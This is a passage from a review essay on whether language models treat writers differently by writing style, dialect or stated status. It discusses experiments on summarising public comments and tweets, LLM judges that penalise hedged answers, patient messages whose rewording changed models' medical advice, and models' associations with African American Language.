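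In an exploratory analysis, the gap in similarity between the street vendor and the financial analyst was wider for comments with lower ratings. If models do give less credit to low-status authors, weak writing might make this worse. But lower-rated comments were probably shorter on average, and a repeated job title makes up more of a short summary than of a long one, so the same quirk of scoring could have produced this pattern too.

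### A summary for every comment

The experiment provides the least evidence about short comments, where style seems most likely to matter. Its 50-word minimum removed 498 comments, nearly three times the number in the final sample. In the Canadian audit, short responses scored about 0.04 lower on coverage, but this experiment could not test whether brevity was the cause.

Each comment also had its own summary, so the comments did not compete for space. The average summary was 55% as long as the comment, and about 9% of summaries were longer than the comment. With that much room, a model seldom has to choose between a well-worded point and a clumsy one. When it summarizes thousands of consultation responses in six sentences, it has to leave out almost everything. A slight preference for formal prose could then decide which points it includes, even if that preference was undetectable in summaries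 of single comments.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may process comments in batches or in several steps, and that small differences could grow or shrink along the way. They had no access to the systems that agencies run, such as Docketscope, and tested the underlying models with a one-line instruction, so their results are a baseline for those systems rather than an audit of them.

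### The claim of linguistic profiling

*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, an abstract from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, makes a much stronger claim. According to the abstract, models authorised for federal use infer people's education from their writing style and "systematically privilege professional discourse". It calls this linguistic profiling.

The abstract describes a test in which models summarise 10,000 federal comments, first with no information about the author and then with varying details of age, gender, education, politics and location. Because the text of each comment stays the same, the test can show what happens when a model is told that a commenter has little education, but not whether the model guesses this from the writing. The abstract also describes the results as coming from "initial testing" and gives no figures for the effect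 of style.

Kim and colleagues' results offer little support for the claim of linguistic profiling. Their occupation effect came from a label that stated the person's job, so the models did not have to infer it. When they added errors that a reader might associate with less schooling, the summaries hardly changed. This does not rule out such profiling, since a model could still respond to plain vocabulary or an informal tone, which the experiment did not vary.

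The two experiments also differ on the size of demographic effects. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* reports an average below 0.5 on an index where 1 means neutral treatment, and interprets this as representing citizens "at less than half of parity". The later experiment found gaps of about 1% for occupation and none for gender. The measures used may explain some of the difference. The abstract gives the example of "She urges", a gendered phrase that appeared only for women. A change of pronoun like this would barely affect an embedding or a reading level. It could still affect how an official reads the summary, but it is a much smaller change than losing half of what someone said.

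Initial tests that use only a few comments can mislead, because even thousands of summaries of the same comments provide little evidence about how a model treats comments in general. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues ran a pilot with about 78,000 pairs of summaries but only four comments. Some models appeared to treat Black and White names differently, by up to 0.45 standard deviations on a combined index, and the direction of the difference varied between models. The main experiment, with 182 comments and partly different models, found no consistent effect of race.

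### Hundreds of opinions in one summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* comes closer to a real consultation, because the models it tested had to fit many people's views into one summary. For its dataset, DeliberationBank, 3,000 people in the United States each answered one of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance or how AI had changed their lives. Eighteen models then summarised between 10 and 300 answers at a time.

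The researchers' small scoring model, trained on human ratings, then estimated how well each summary represented each person whose answer went into it. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.125 corresponds to one point on the human raters' five-point scale.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 answers to each of two questions and asked respondents whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On the question about the effects of tariffs, those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower for representation than everyone else, or about two-thirds of a rating point. On the question about how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was only about 0.02.

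They also identified minorities with an algorithm rather than by asking people. It compared the embeddings of answers with the same stance or topic and picked out those with few close neighbours. Across all ten questions, these answers scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, or roughly 0.3 of a rating point. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only about 0.001, so the smaller size of the minority groups does not explain the gap. The two methods mostly identified different people, with an overlap of less than 10%.

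The introduction to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists "order bias" among its findings, but the paper's tests do not support this. The researchers gave two models 500 and then 1,000 answers and checked whether a person's place in the list affected how well the summary represented them. They found no consistent trend, so responding late to a consultation may not put people at a disadvantage, at least with these two models.

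The study did not test whether length, formality or confidence affected representation. It suggests that people who considered themselves a minority tended to write "with less confidence or clarity", which made their answers easier to overlook. The evidence is a few examples, including someone who was unsure whether tariffs would help or harm and wanted more data. But that uncertainty is the person's opinion, not just a way of expressing it, so a summary that leaves it out omits their opinion.

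Style could also have affected the results in ways the study did not check. The algorithm that found unusual answers relied on embeddings, which can reflect wording as well as meaning. The scoring model's scores also matched human ratings only moderately well. If it gave lower scores to people who wrote hesitantly or briefly, some of the gap would come from the scoring rather than the summaries. Researchers could first check the existing data by comparing people who took the same side on a question but wrote at different lengths or with different numbers of hedges. A better test would be an experiment that rewrote one answer among several hundred in a different style and checked whether its point stayed in the summary.

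### Dialect in summaries of tweets

Research on dialect in summaries began with older, simpler systems. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (Keswani and Celis, 2020) tested seven algorithms that produce *extractive* summaries, which consist of posts copied whole from the original collection. Some score a post by how often its words occur, and others by how similar it is to the rest of the collection. One is a neural network trained on news articles.

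The posts came from a collection of tweets from 2013. A statistical model built with census data had used the language of each tweet to estimate the probability that its writer was Black and the probability that its writer was White. Keswani and Celis kept only tweets for which one of these probabilities was at least 99%, which left about 102,000 in African American Language (AAL) and 1.06 million in White-associated English.

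They then drew collections of 5,000 posts, varied the share written in AAL from 8.7% to 90%, and had each algorithm choose 50 posts. The summaries nearly always contained a smaller share of AAL than the collection did. This was true even when most of the collection was in AAL, so being in the minority does not alone explain the result. In a second test, all the posts in a collection shared a keyword. AAL was under-represented for many keywords but not all. For "morning", AAL posts made up about 20% of the collection but at least 40% of the posts chosen by two of the algorithms.

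These tests did not compare two versions of the same post, so the groups could also have differed in topic. The keyword test reduces that problem but does not remove it. The AAL posts were also shorter, averaging about 8 words against about 11 for the others, and Keswani and Celis suspect that such differences affected the scores. If so, some of the apparent penalty for dialect may be due to length. They also point to the smaller vocabulary of the AAL posts, 57,000 words against 258,000, but the other group had ten times as many posts, and a larger collection nearly always contains more distinct words.

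Their correction does not require anyone to label the dialect of the posts being summarised. It starts with a small *control set* of example posts, in this case 14 in AAL and 14 in White-associated English. For every post x and every example z, it calculates a combined score:

score(x, z) = (1 − α) × A(x) + α × sim(x, z)

Here A(x) is the importance that the original algorithm gives post x, and sim(x, z) is the post's similarity to example z, measured with embeddings. The number α sets the balance between them, and Keswani and Celis mostly used 0.5. The method takes the highest-scoring post for each of the 28 examples, then the next highest for each, and continues until the summary is full. Since half the examples are in AAL, half of the choices favour posts similar to an AAL example.

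The table shows the share of AAL posts in 50-post summaries for two keywords, before and after the correction. AAL made up 10% of the posts containing "funny" and 11% of those containing "twitter".

| Algorithm | "funny" before | "funny" after | "twitter" before | "twitter" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Hybrid TF-IDF | 4% | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| LexRank | 4% | 22% | 4% | 22% |
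| TextRank | 6% | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| SummaRuNNer | 6% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Centroid-Word2Vec | 2% | 10% | 6% | 12% |

The correction raised AAL's share of the summary in nine of the twelve cases, but it did not reliably bring that share into line with AAL's share of the original posts. With LexRank, the share in the summary ended up twice as high as in the original posts, and with TextRank it fell even further short. A user can adjust α or the examples, but needs some labelled posts to know whether the adjustment has worked.

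The correction also made summaries somewhat less relevant, though the loss was small in the one case that Keswani and Celis checked by hand. In a separate test on tweets about an allergy drug, which aimed to balance men and women, summaries chosen by people contained an average of 63 relevant posts out of 100, while a corrected summary contained 56. The choice of examples also matters, because a control set with the wrong dialects can make a summary less diverse. The paper recommends regular public audits in which the communities concerned help choose the examples.

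These results do not show how current language models treat AAL. Such models usually paraphrase, so a summary may contain no AAL and still include every point that AAL writers made. Counting posts would not show whether it did. In a useful test, AAL speakers would write matched versions of the same comments, and researchers would place them among many others and check which points reached the summary. The experiment by Kim and colleagues cannot replace such a test. A few of its added errors, such as missing verb endings, resemble features of AAL, but scattering them through a comment does not reproduce the dialect's grammar or vocabulary.

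The correction is still relevant when a report quotes the public directly. Choosing a dozen comments to print from several thousand is extractive summarisation, and officials could use a control set to check that the quotations do not all come from people who write like officials.

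## Experiments on hedged and confident wording

The experiments on public comments did not vary how sure the commenters sounded. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking LLM judges to grade factual answers, research papers and job interviews. In most of these tests the judges gave hedged text lower marks, but the size of the penalty varied widely. One judge rejected about half of the correct answers when they contained a hedge, while another treated hedged and unhedged answers alike. The size depends largely on what the judge has to decide and what it can check. Part of the penalty may be justified, since some hedges express real doubt.

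### Markers of doubt and certainty

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER to test this. They took the 20 phrases language models most often use to express doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and the 20 they most often use to express certainty, such as "very confidently". They used GPT-4o to add the phrases to existing answers, and people checked the results.

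Five judges then did two tasks. In the first, they saw a factual question, a reference answer and one other answer, and decided whether that other answer was correct. In the second, they saw an instruction and two answers, without a reference answer, and had to pick the only correct one. They saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often they accepted correct answers written by GPT-4, and how often they picked the correct answer from a pair.

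| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, confident | Accepted, hedged | Picked, both plain | Picked, correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

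Hedging usually affected larger models less, but GPT-4o lost 19 points on hedged answers in the first task, far more than the older GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. Hedging also made judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. Because it rejected hedged answers of every kind, it only appeared to be a better judge of the wrong ones.

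Confident phrases usually lowered scores too, so the judges generally scored plain wording highest. When GPT-4o compared a correct answer containing a confident phrase with a plain wrong one, its accuracy fell by 2.4 points, about half of the 5.0 points it lost when the correct answer was hedged. Some of the penalty may therefore be for adding any phrase, or for adding an awkward one. A careful reader might, for instance, mark down the English in one of the paper's examples, "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

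Some of the hedges are also stronger than "I think". Another example begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer. A strict judge could take that as declining to answer, but people did not. Lee and colleagues gave nine people 100 of the questions with the reference answers, and three people judged each style of answer. Their judgments were right 87.3% of the time on plain and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

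The best-known result comes from a separate test in which Llama-3-70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. A company using this test to choose between the two models would have picked the weaker one because of the hedges.

This drop is more than twice the 16.5 points the same judge lost on the benchmark's pairs. The likely reason is that the benchmark always paired a right answer with a wrong one. Here both could be right, or both wrong, so the judge often had little except wording to separate them. The researchers tested only this judge, and GPT-4o, which was much steadier on the benchmark's pairs, might have shown a smaller drop.

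### A pilot result that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, set out to extend EMBER to other languages and got a different result. They wrote short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a correct and an incorrect answer, each in an assertive version and a hedged version that began with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, always had a reference answer.

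In Datta and Baitalik's pilot, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. The pilot had just 80 items, built from five questions, so these percentages represent 19 and 12 answers out of 20. When they read the errors, they found that some Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, and that the judge could have misread them.

The researchers rewrote the sentence templates, added automatic checks and expanded the set to 320 questions, or 5,120 items. The gap disappeared, with GPT-4o-mini accepting 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones, a difference of one answer in 1,280. It made ten errors in the whole set. Seven came from a question about the Moon for which the answer marked wrong was "Luna", another name for the Moon.

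Datta and Baitalik attribute the change to the better templates. They are probably right, but they also changed the questions, and five questions could have given a misleading result even with perfect Hindi. Running the old templates on the new questions would show which change was responsible. Either way, the pilot shows that small tests of style can mislead, because its 35-point bias did not appear in a larger test.

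The judge still favoured assertive answers when it compared two at a time:

| Answers compared | Assertive won | Hedged won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one correct, assertive one wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie. When both answers were correct, it should have declared a tie but almost never did, although it declared one in 89% of the pairs in which both were wrong. A confident wrong answer beat a hedged correct one in only two of 1,280 comparisons. Datta and Baitalik conclude that assertiveness works as a tie-breaker when correctness does not decide the outcome.

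They suggest that the assertive sentence is preferred because it looks more like the reference answer. Length could also contribute, since the hedged version is always a few words longer. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length as the hedge to the assertive version would show how much of the preference is due to the doubt expressed.

These results do not refute EMBER. Faulty Hindi cannot explain a penalty that Lee and colleagues found in English, and the two studies used different judges and hedges of different strength. Datta and Baitalik's questions were also so easy for a judge given the answers that a slight bias against hedges could show up only in ties. They tested only one small model on short factual answers and had not yet compared it with human judges.

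### Research papers graded one at a time

Hedges can also lower scores when a judge sees only one text, if it has a finer scale and no reference answer. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5 wrote a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each paper, with instructions to leave the evidence and the scope of the claims unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

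All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a ratio that ranged from 1.3 to 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many papers received the same score both times, and the average difference was only 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1 for GPT-5.5. But small differences can change the decision near a cut-off. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. Its average scores were close to 4.5, which made different decisions on the two versions especially likely.

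Hedges caused more of the difference in scores than confident phrases did. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three models the researchers tested this on, while removing words such as "clearly" had a clear effect on only one. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above them.

The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, far more than the 1.5 in the original papers. The researchers checked that the versions matched in meaning, and their automatic measures gave high scores, but a sample passage shows how hard it is to change the hedging without changing the meaning. In the confident version, the method changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content, but in the cautious version it does so "while seeking to preserve" its content. The second wording leaves open whether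 the method worked, which could reasonably matter to a reviewer.

### Hedged answers in job interviews

The same difficulty is more serious in a study of hiring. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 interview questions, mostly for software engineers, each paired with a hedged and a confident answer. GPT-4o wrote the variations, and people checked them. Seven models, most of them small, scored the answers from 1 to 5 in simulated ten-question interviews, then decided whether the candidate should advance.

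All seven models scored hedged answers lower than confident ones and rejected hedging candidates more often. In the paper, hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, so hedged answers scored about 20% lower. The paper gives the difference as 25.6%, which is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored. The gap ranged from about 0.4 points for the smallest DeepSeek model to 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

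This measures a bias against hedging only if the answers were otherwise equal, and the paper's examples suggest they were not. One question is how the candidate balances several projects. The hedged answer begins "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact" and adds that the candidate keeps track of deadlines. The confident answer is "I use task management tools, set clear priorities, and allocate time efficiently", followed by a few words about the result. Only the confident candidate mentions tools, and only the hedging one mentions urgency, impact and deadlines. An interviewer could reasonably prefer either answer for its content, regardless of the hedging.

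In another pair, both candidates name problem-solving as a strength. The confident one applies "efficient algorithms", while the hedging one enjoys "finding efficient solutions". Such details matter because the scoring guide reserves the higher marks for answers with good examples. The models' explanations mentioned missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues consider these shares similar enough to show that the level of detail was the same, but a higher share for the hedged interviews is also what one would expect if their answers contained less detail.

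The researchers also used a loose standard for equivalence. In instructions meant to reduce the bias, they told the models to give equal marks to a candidate who had learned about a company's recent expansion and one who had done some research and believed they "saw something about a recent expansion". The second candidate seems to remember less, and although a fair interviewer might overlook that, the two answers do not show the same knowledge.

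Some of the gap is probably still due to hedging, given what other studies found with tighter controls, but the measured size is unreliable. A better test would add "I think" to an answer and change nothing else. Kharchenko and colleagues also link hedging to gender, citing a study in which women in interviews used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men used 20.3. The difference is only about 9%, so even a heavy penalty per hedge would produce only a small gap between men and women.

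In a smaller test, the researchers removed words such as "the" and "a" from the answers, as some non-native English speakers do. The scores changed significantly for four of the seven models. The paper doesn't report how large the changes were, so they are hard to compare with the finding that scattered errors barely affected summaries of public comments.

### Interviews in natural speech

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) used real interviews instead of written examples. They recorded about 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK, a few of them Irish or American, answering general interview questions on video. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers removed names and places. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the transcripts on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

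The Indian transcripts scored lower than the British ones on almost every measure. GPT-4o's median hireability rating was 2.75 out of 5 for the Indian candidates and 3.25 for the British ones, and its median storytelling ratings were 2 and 3, respectively. Gemini's ratings showed the same pattern except on self-promotion, where the gap was not significant.

Rao and colleagues then checked whether features of language explained the gap. Longer sentences and simpler, more readable language were both associated with lower scores. Neither the share of hedging words nor the share of assertive words had a significant effect on any of the four ratings. After the researchers adjusted for these features, British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability.

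They read this as a sign that the models favour Western ways of speaking. That is possible, but the groups also differed in other ways. All the Indian candidates were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British candidates were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Without ratings from human recruiters, the study cannot show how much of the gap reflects better answers.

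The researchers also put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts. Each transcript appeared under eight names that signalled different combinations of gender, caste and region. Caste and region had no significant effect. Gender slightly affected two ratings, but these effects disappeared in follow-up comparisons. This agrees with the experiment on public comments, where names barely mattered. But all the names were Indian, so the researchers did not test whether a British name would have raised the scores.

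In this study, as in the Canadian consultation, people who hedged more in their own words did not do worse. One explanation is that a few uses of "maybe" in a long spoken interview are spread over many claims, while in EMBER the whole answer could be a single sentence, with the hedge on the exact claim the judge had to assess. People who hedge may also differ in ways that help them, such as giving more thoughtful answers, and a study of natural speech cannot separate the effect of those differences from the effect of hedging.

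### Is it rational to discount a hedge?

People often hedge because they are unsure, and unsure people are more often wrong, so a judge that trusts hedged claims less could be reasoning well. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a reader who knew nothing else would be right to trust the hedged ones less.

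However, hedging is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A large penalty for hedging would throw out many correct answers and still miss most of the errors.

People face the same trade-off. In one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), only an AI system's mistakes contained hedges. People accepted 34% of those mistakes, down from 59%, and still accepted most of its correct statements. In another condition, the system decided when to hedge, and about three in ten of its hedges were on correct statements. Acceptance of those statements fell from 87% to 49%, although the sample was too small for a firm conclusion about this condition.

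This defence works only if the judge lacks a better way to tell whether the claim is true. Suppose it has an answer key. Then, for a factual answer,

P(correct | answer, key, hedge) = P(correct | answer, key)

where P is the probability that the answer is correct, given what stands after the bar. The key already settles the matter, so the hedge should change nothing. If the question is who discovered the structure of DNA and the key names Watson and Crick, "I think it was Watson and Crick" is as correct as the same names without "I think". EMBER's first task meets this condition, so the 19 points that GPT-4o lost there are hard to defend, except where a hedge amounted to a refusal. Datta and Baitalik's comparisons meet it as well. Their judge knew that both answers were correct and still almost never called a tie.

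Wrong answers allow a different test. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank four versions of an answer in this order:

direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

All five reward models scored the wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. A hedge should have the opposite effect if it is a useful warning, because it gives the reader a reason to check the answer. In Datta and Baitalik's test, GPT-4o-mini also favoured the assertive answer in 116 of the 146 pairs of wrong answers that it did not call a tie.

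A reward model has no answer key, and Fein and colleagues deliberately chose questions that such models often get wrong. A model that cannot identify a wrong answer might treat hedging as evidence against it and direct wording as evidence for it, which would be a reasonable mistake. The test is therefore most informative on questions where the model can rank the plain answers correctly.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reasons that a model may be responding sensibly when it marks a text down for some cue if competent people do the same. The cues it tested included appeals to authority and to popular opinion, but not hedges. People's ratings stayed the same while the model's fell. The nearest equivalent for hedges is EMBER's test with nine people, who also ignored them. But even if people did mark hedged text down, that would not prove a model's penalty is rational, since human raters may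 themselves prefer confident wording.

The studies of research papers and job interviews are weaker evidence against the defence. In both, the person who wrote the text knows more about the subject than the judge does. A researcher who writes that a method "may" work could have doubts that the results do not show, and a candidate who is "fairly comfortable" with a programming language may be telling the truth. The experimenters added the hedges, so the hedges carried no such information, but the judge could not know that. A judge that sensibly marks down hedges in ordinary writing would therefore look biased in these tests. To show a fault, researchers would have to measure how much real hedges reveal about a paper or a candidate, and then show that the models penalise hedges more than this justifies.

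Whether to discount a hedged public comment depends on what the person is hedging. One commenter wrote that you "probably have to phone to cancel, which seems a bit unfair". "Probably" hedges a factual claim, so some caution is reasonable, as it is when a patient is unsure when a symptom began. "Seems a bit" hedges the commenter's own opinion, which no one else knows better, so it is no reason to discount that opinion.

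None of these experiments tested hedged opinions, or whether a model leaves hedged comments out of a summary when it can't include everything. The closest evidence is Datta and Baitalik's result on ties. In a large consultation, many people make the same point, so a model that can quote only one of them is often choosing between equally good comments. If it behaves as GPT-4o-mini did, it will almost always quote someone who sounded sure.

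## Experiments on how users phrase their questions

People also ask models for advice, and the style of a question can change the answer. Researchers have tested this mostly with patients' messages and with African American Language (AAL). Rewording a patient's message changed the advice, though less than a widely quoted figure suggests. Models associated people who wrote in AAL with worse traits, but few studies checked whether those people got worse answers.

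### Three ways to fail a writer

Suppose a patient writes, "been throwin up 2 days, them pills dont do nothin". A model could give this patient worse advice than it would give someone who reported the same thing formally. It might *misunderstand* the message, perhaps by reading the double negative to mean that the pills work. It might understand the message but *discount* it, treating the vomiting as less serious. Or it might *judge the writer*, for example as careless or uneducated. That judgement may lead the model to discount the message, but it can also do harm by itself, for instance by making the answer condescending.

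A model that reads dialect perfectly could still discount it, so it matters which failure a study can detect:

| What researchers do | Misunderstanding | Discounting | Judging the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a message and compare the advice | Detects a change, but not its cause | Detects a change, but not its cause | No |
| Ask a model to describe the writer | No | No | Yes |
| Ask dialect speakers to rate the answers | Yes | Only if the raters notice it | Partly, through condescension or stereotypes |

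Researchers could tell whether a model misunderstood a message or discounted it by also asking the model to restate the facts. If the restatements matched but the advice differed, the model would have discounted the message. The medical studies below did not do this.

### Altered patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine altered versions of each of 61 patient questions attached to invented cancer records and 147 health questions from Reddit. They used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to swap the patient's gender, remove signs of gender, or add uncertain or dramatic language. They used a simple program for the other changes, such as adding typos and extra white space or putting everything in lower case.

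GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. Llama-3-8B then identified whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or get a test or other medical resource. The researchers had doctors' answers for most of the messages, so they could also check which changes in advice were errors.

A model can give different advice when run twice on the same message. The researchers therefore took the share of answers that changed when they altered the message and subtracted the share that changed when they reran the original. The table shows the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

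| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
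| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only messages with a doctor's answer, so it can exceed the one before it.

The paper found an average increase of 7 to 9% in how often the advice changed, in either direction. The university's press release, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, misreported this as "a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine alterations. By the paper's averages, the advice changed 7.3 percentage points more often, switched to managing at home 4.6 points more often, and wrongly switched to managing at home 4.1 points more often. Averaging the table's nine rows gives slightly different figures of 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6 points.

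Even the 4.6 points may overstate the rise in advice to stay at home, because the measure counts only switches towards less care. If a model switched five patients in a hundred to staying at home and another five away from it, the total would stay the same, but the measure would count the first five. Gourabathina and colleagues also report that overall accuracy did not change, so some other answers must have improved. They describe their results as evidence that the models are brittle, not that any particular alteration reliably reduces care. Brittleness is still a serious problem for a patient whom a model wrongly tells to stay at home.

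### Which alterations mattered most

Dramatic language had the largest effect in every column. It also lengthened the messages by 10 to 15%, more than any other alteration, and it could change their content. In one example, "Is this a side effect of my treatment" became "Is this really a side effect of my treatment", which suggests doubt. The uncertain version of the same message began "I think I've developed a rash", though the patient was sure in the original. Some of the changed advice may therefore be a reasonable response to different information.

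The ranking also changed when the researchers used a setting meant to make each model's answers repeatable. Swapping gender then changed the advice most, and dramatic language came fourth. But this second test is hard to interpret, because its table shows a change rate of 24% for unaltered messages, while the researchers assume in the text that the rate is zero.

Typos changed the advice about as often as the other alterations did, but didn't clearly shift it towards managing at home. The example has four errors in 30 words, whereas Kim and colleagues added about two per hundred words to public comments. Together, the two experiments suggest that typos can make advice less consistent without making a model take the writer less seriously. Writing everything in lower case, as many people do online, shifted more advice towards staying at home, although it changed no words.

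In a separate test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most of them in the style of medical exams. Altering the cases lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The drop was 7.5 points when the models read a written case and 6.9 to 7.6 points in the three conversational formats, so the figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. Average losses were also similar across very different alterations, such as swapping gender and typing in capitals, which suggests a common cause unrelated to any particular style.

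The researchers also looked for signs that the models' advice depended on assumptions about the writer. After removing all signs of gender, they asked each model to guess whether the patient was male or female. The guesses were barely better than chance, but the advice differed between patients the models guessed were male and those they guessed were female. The perceived gender may have affected the advice, or the illness may have affected both the guess and the advice. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it guessed were female, but the researchers had not yet checked whether those patients had less urgent problems.

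*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively, and advises users to hedge.

### Would a doctor react the same way?

As with hedged answers, comparing models with people helps show whether a model's reaction is reasonable. If "I think I've developed a rash" changes a model's advice but not a doctor's, the model's reaction is more likely to be a mistake.

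*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 800 texts based on 200 cases. Half of the cases were patient messages, each used in its original form and in four altered versions, with gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain language or dramatic language. The other half were formal case descriptions, each also turned into an AI-written conversation and a summary of that conversation. Four models and 36 medical students answered the same three questions about care, with three students reading each text. The paper calls the students clinicians, but their limited experience makes them an imperfect substitute for practising doctors.

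The students recommended managing at home far more often than the models, by about 37 percentage points. The models almost never recommended it and almost always recommended tests or other resources. To compare how stable the answers were, the researchers used *mutual information*, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one:

I = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

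Here a is the answer to the original text, b is the answer to the altered text, and the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. The students scored higher than the models on almost every comparison, and Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that style and gender affected the models more than they affected the students.

Mutual information is a poor measure for such one-sided answers. A model that says no to every patient, both before and after the alteration, scores zero even though its advice never changed. People who say yes to half the patients and then change one answer in ten, equally in both directions, score 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms). The models would therefore have scored low on the questions about managing at home and about tests even if style had no effect on them. The conclusion may still be right, but a count of changed answers would be better evidence.

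The researchers did use such a count for the conversations and summaries, and by that measure the students changed their answers more than the models did. When given summaries, the students gave over 30% more advice to manage at home and recommended 20% fewer tests and other resources. Different students read each version, which would make individual answers vary but does not easily explain such a large shift in the average.

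The students may have been right to change their advice, because the AI patient in the conversations revealed only what the AI doctor asked about, and important details could have been left out. The models' consistency is not clearly a strength, since a model that recommends tests for nearly everyone will do so whether or not the details are there. An official who reads only an AI summary of public comments may miss important details in much the same way as the students.

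### What models associate with AAL

The dialect studies ask more directly whether models judge the writer. The best-known is Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later published in *Nature*. They adapted the *matched-guise test*, in which people hear the same message in two accents or languages and then describe the speakers. Their version gives a model a sentence such as "A person who says ... is", fills the gap with a tweet in AAL or its standard English equivalent, and measures how likely the model is to continue with a given trait. The score for a trait t is the average over all pairs of

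log [P(t | AAL tweet) / P(t | standard tweet)]

A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with AAL. Most of the models Hofmann and colleagues tested associated AAL with traits more negative than those people had associated with African Americans in any survey since the 1930s. When the prompt named the person's race instead, the traits were more favourable. They also found bias in the models' hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal convictions. Neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem.

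*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi et al., 2025) tested the effect of such training more directly by measuring the same models before and after it. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with three methods that use human preferences, and Mistral 7B with one of them. The hidden associations barely changed. Both before and after training, Llama 3 linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits to AAL and neutral ones to standard English. This pattern also persisted when the researchers translated about 75,000 training examples into AAL.

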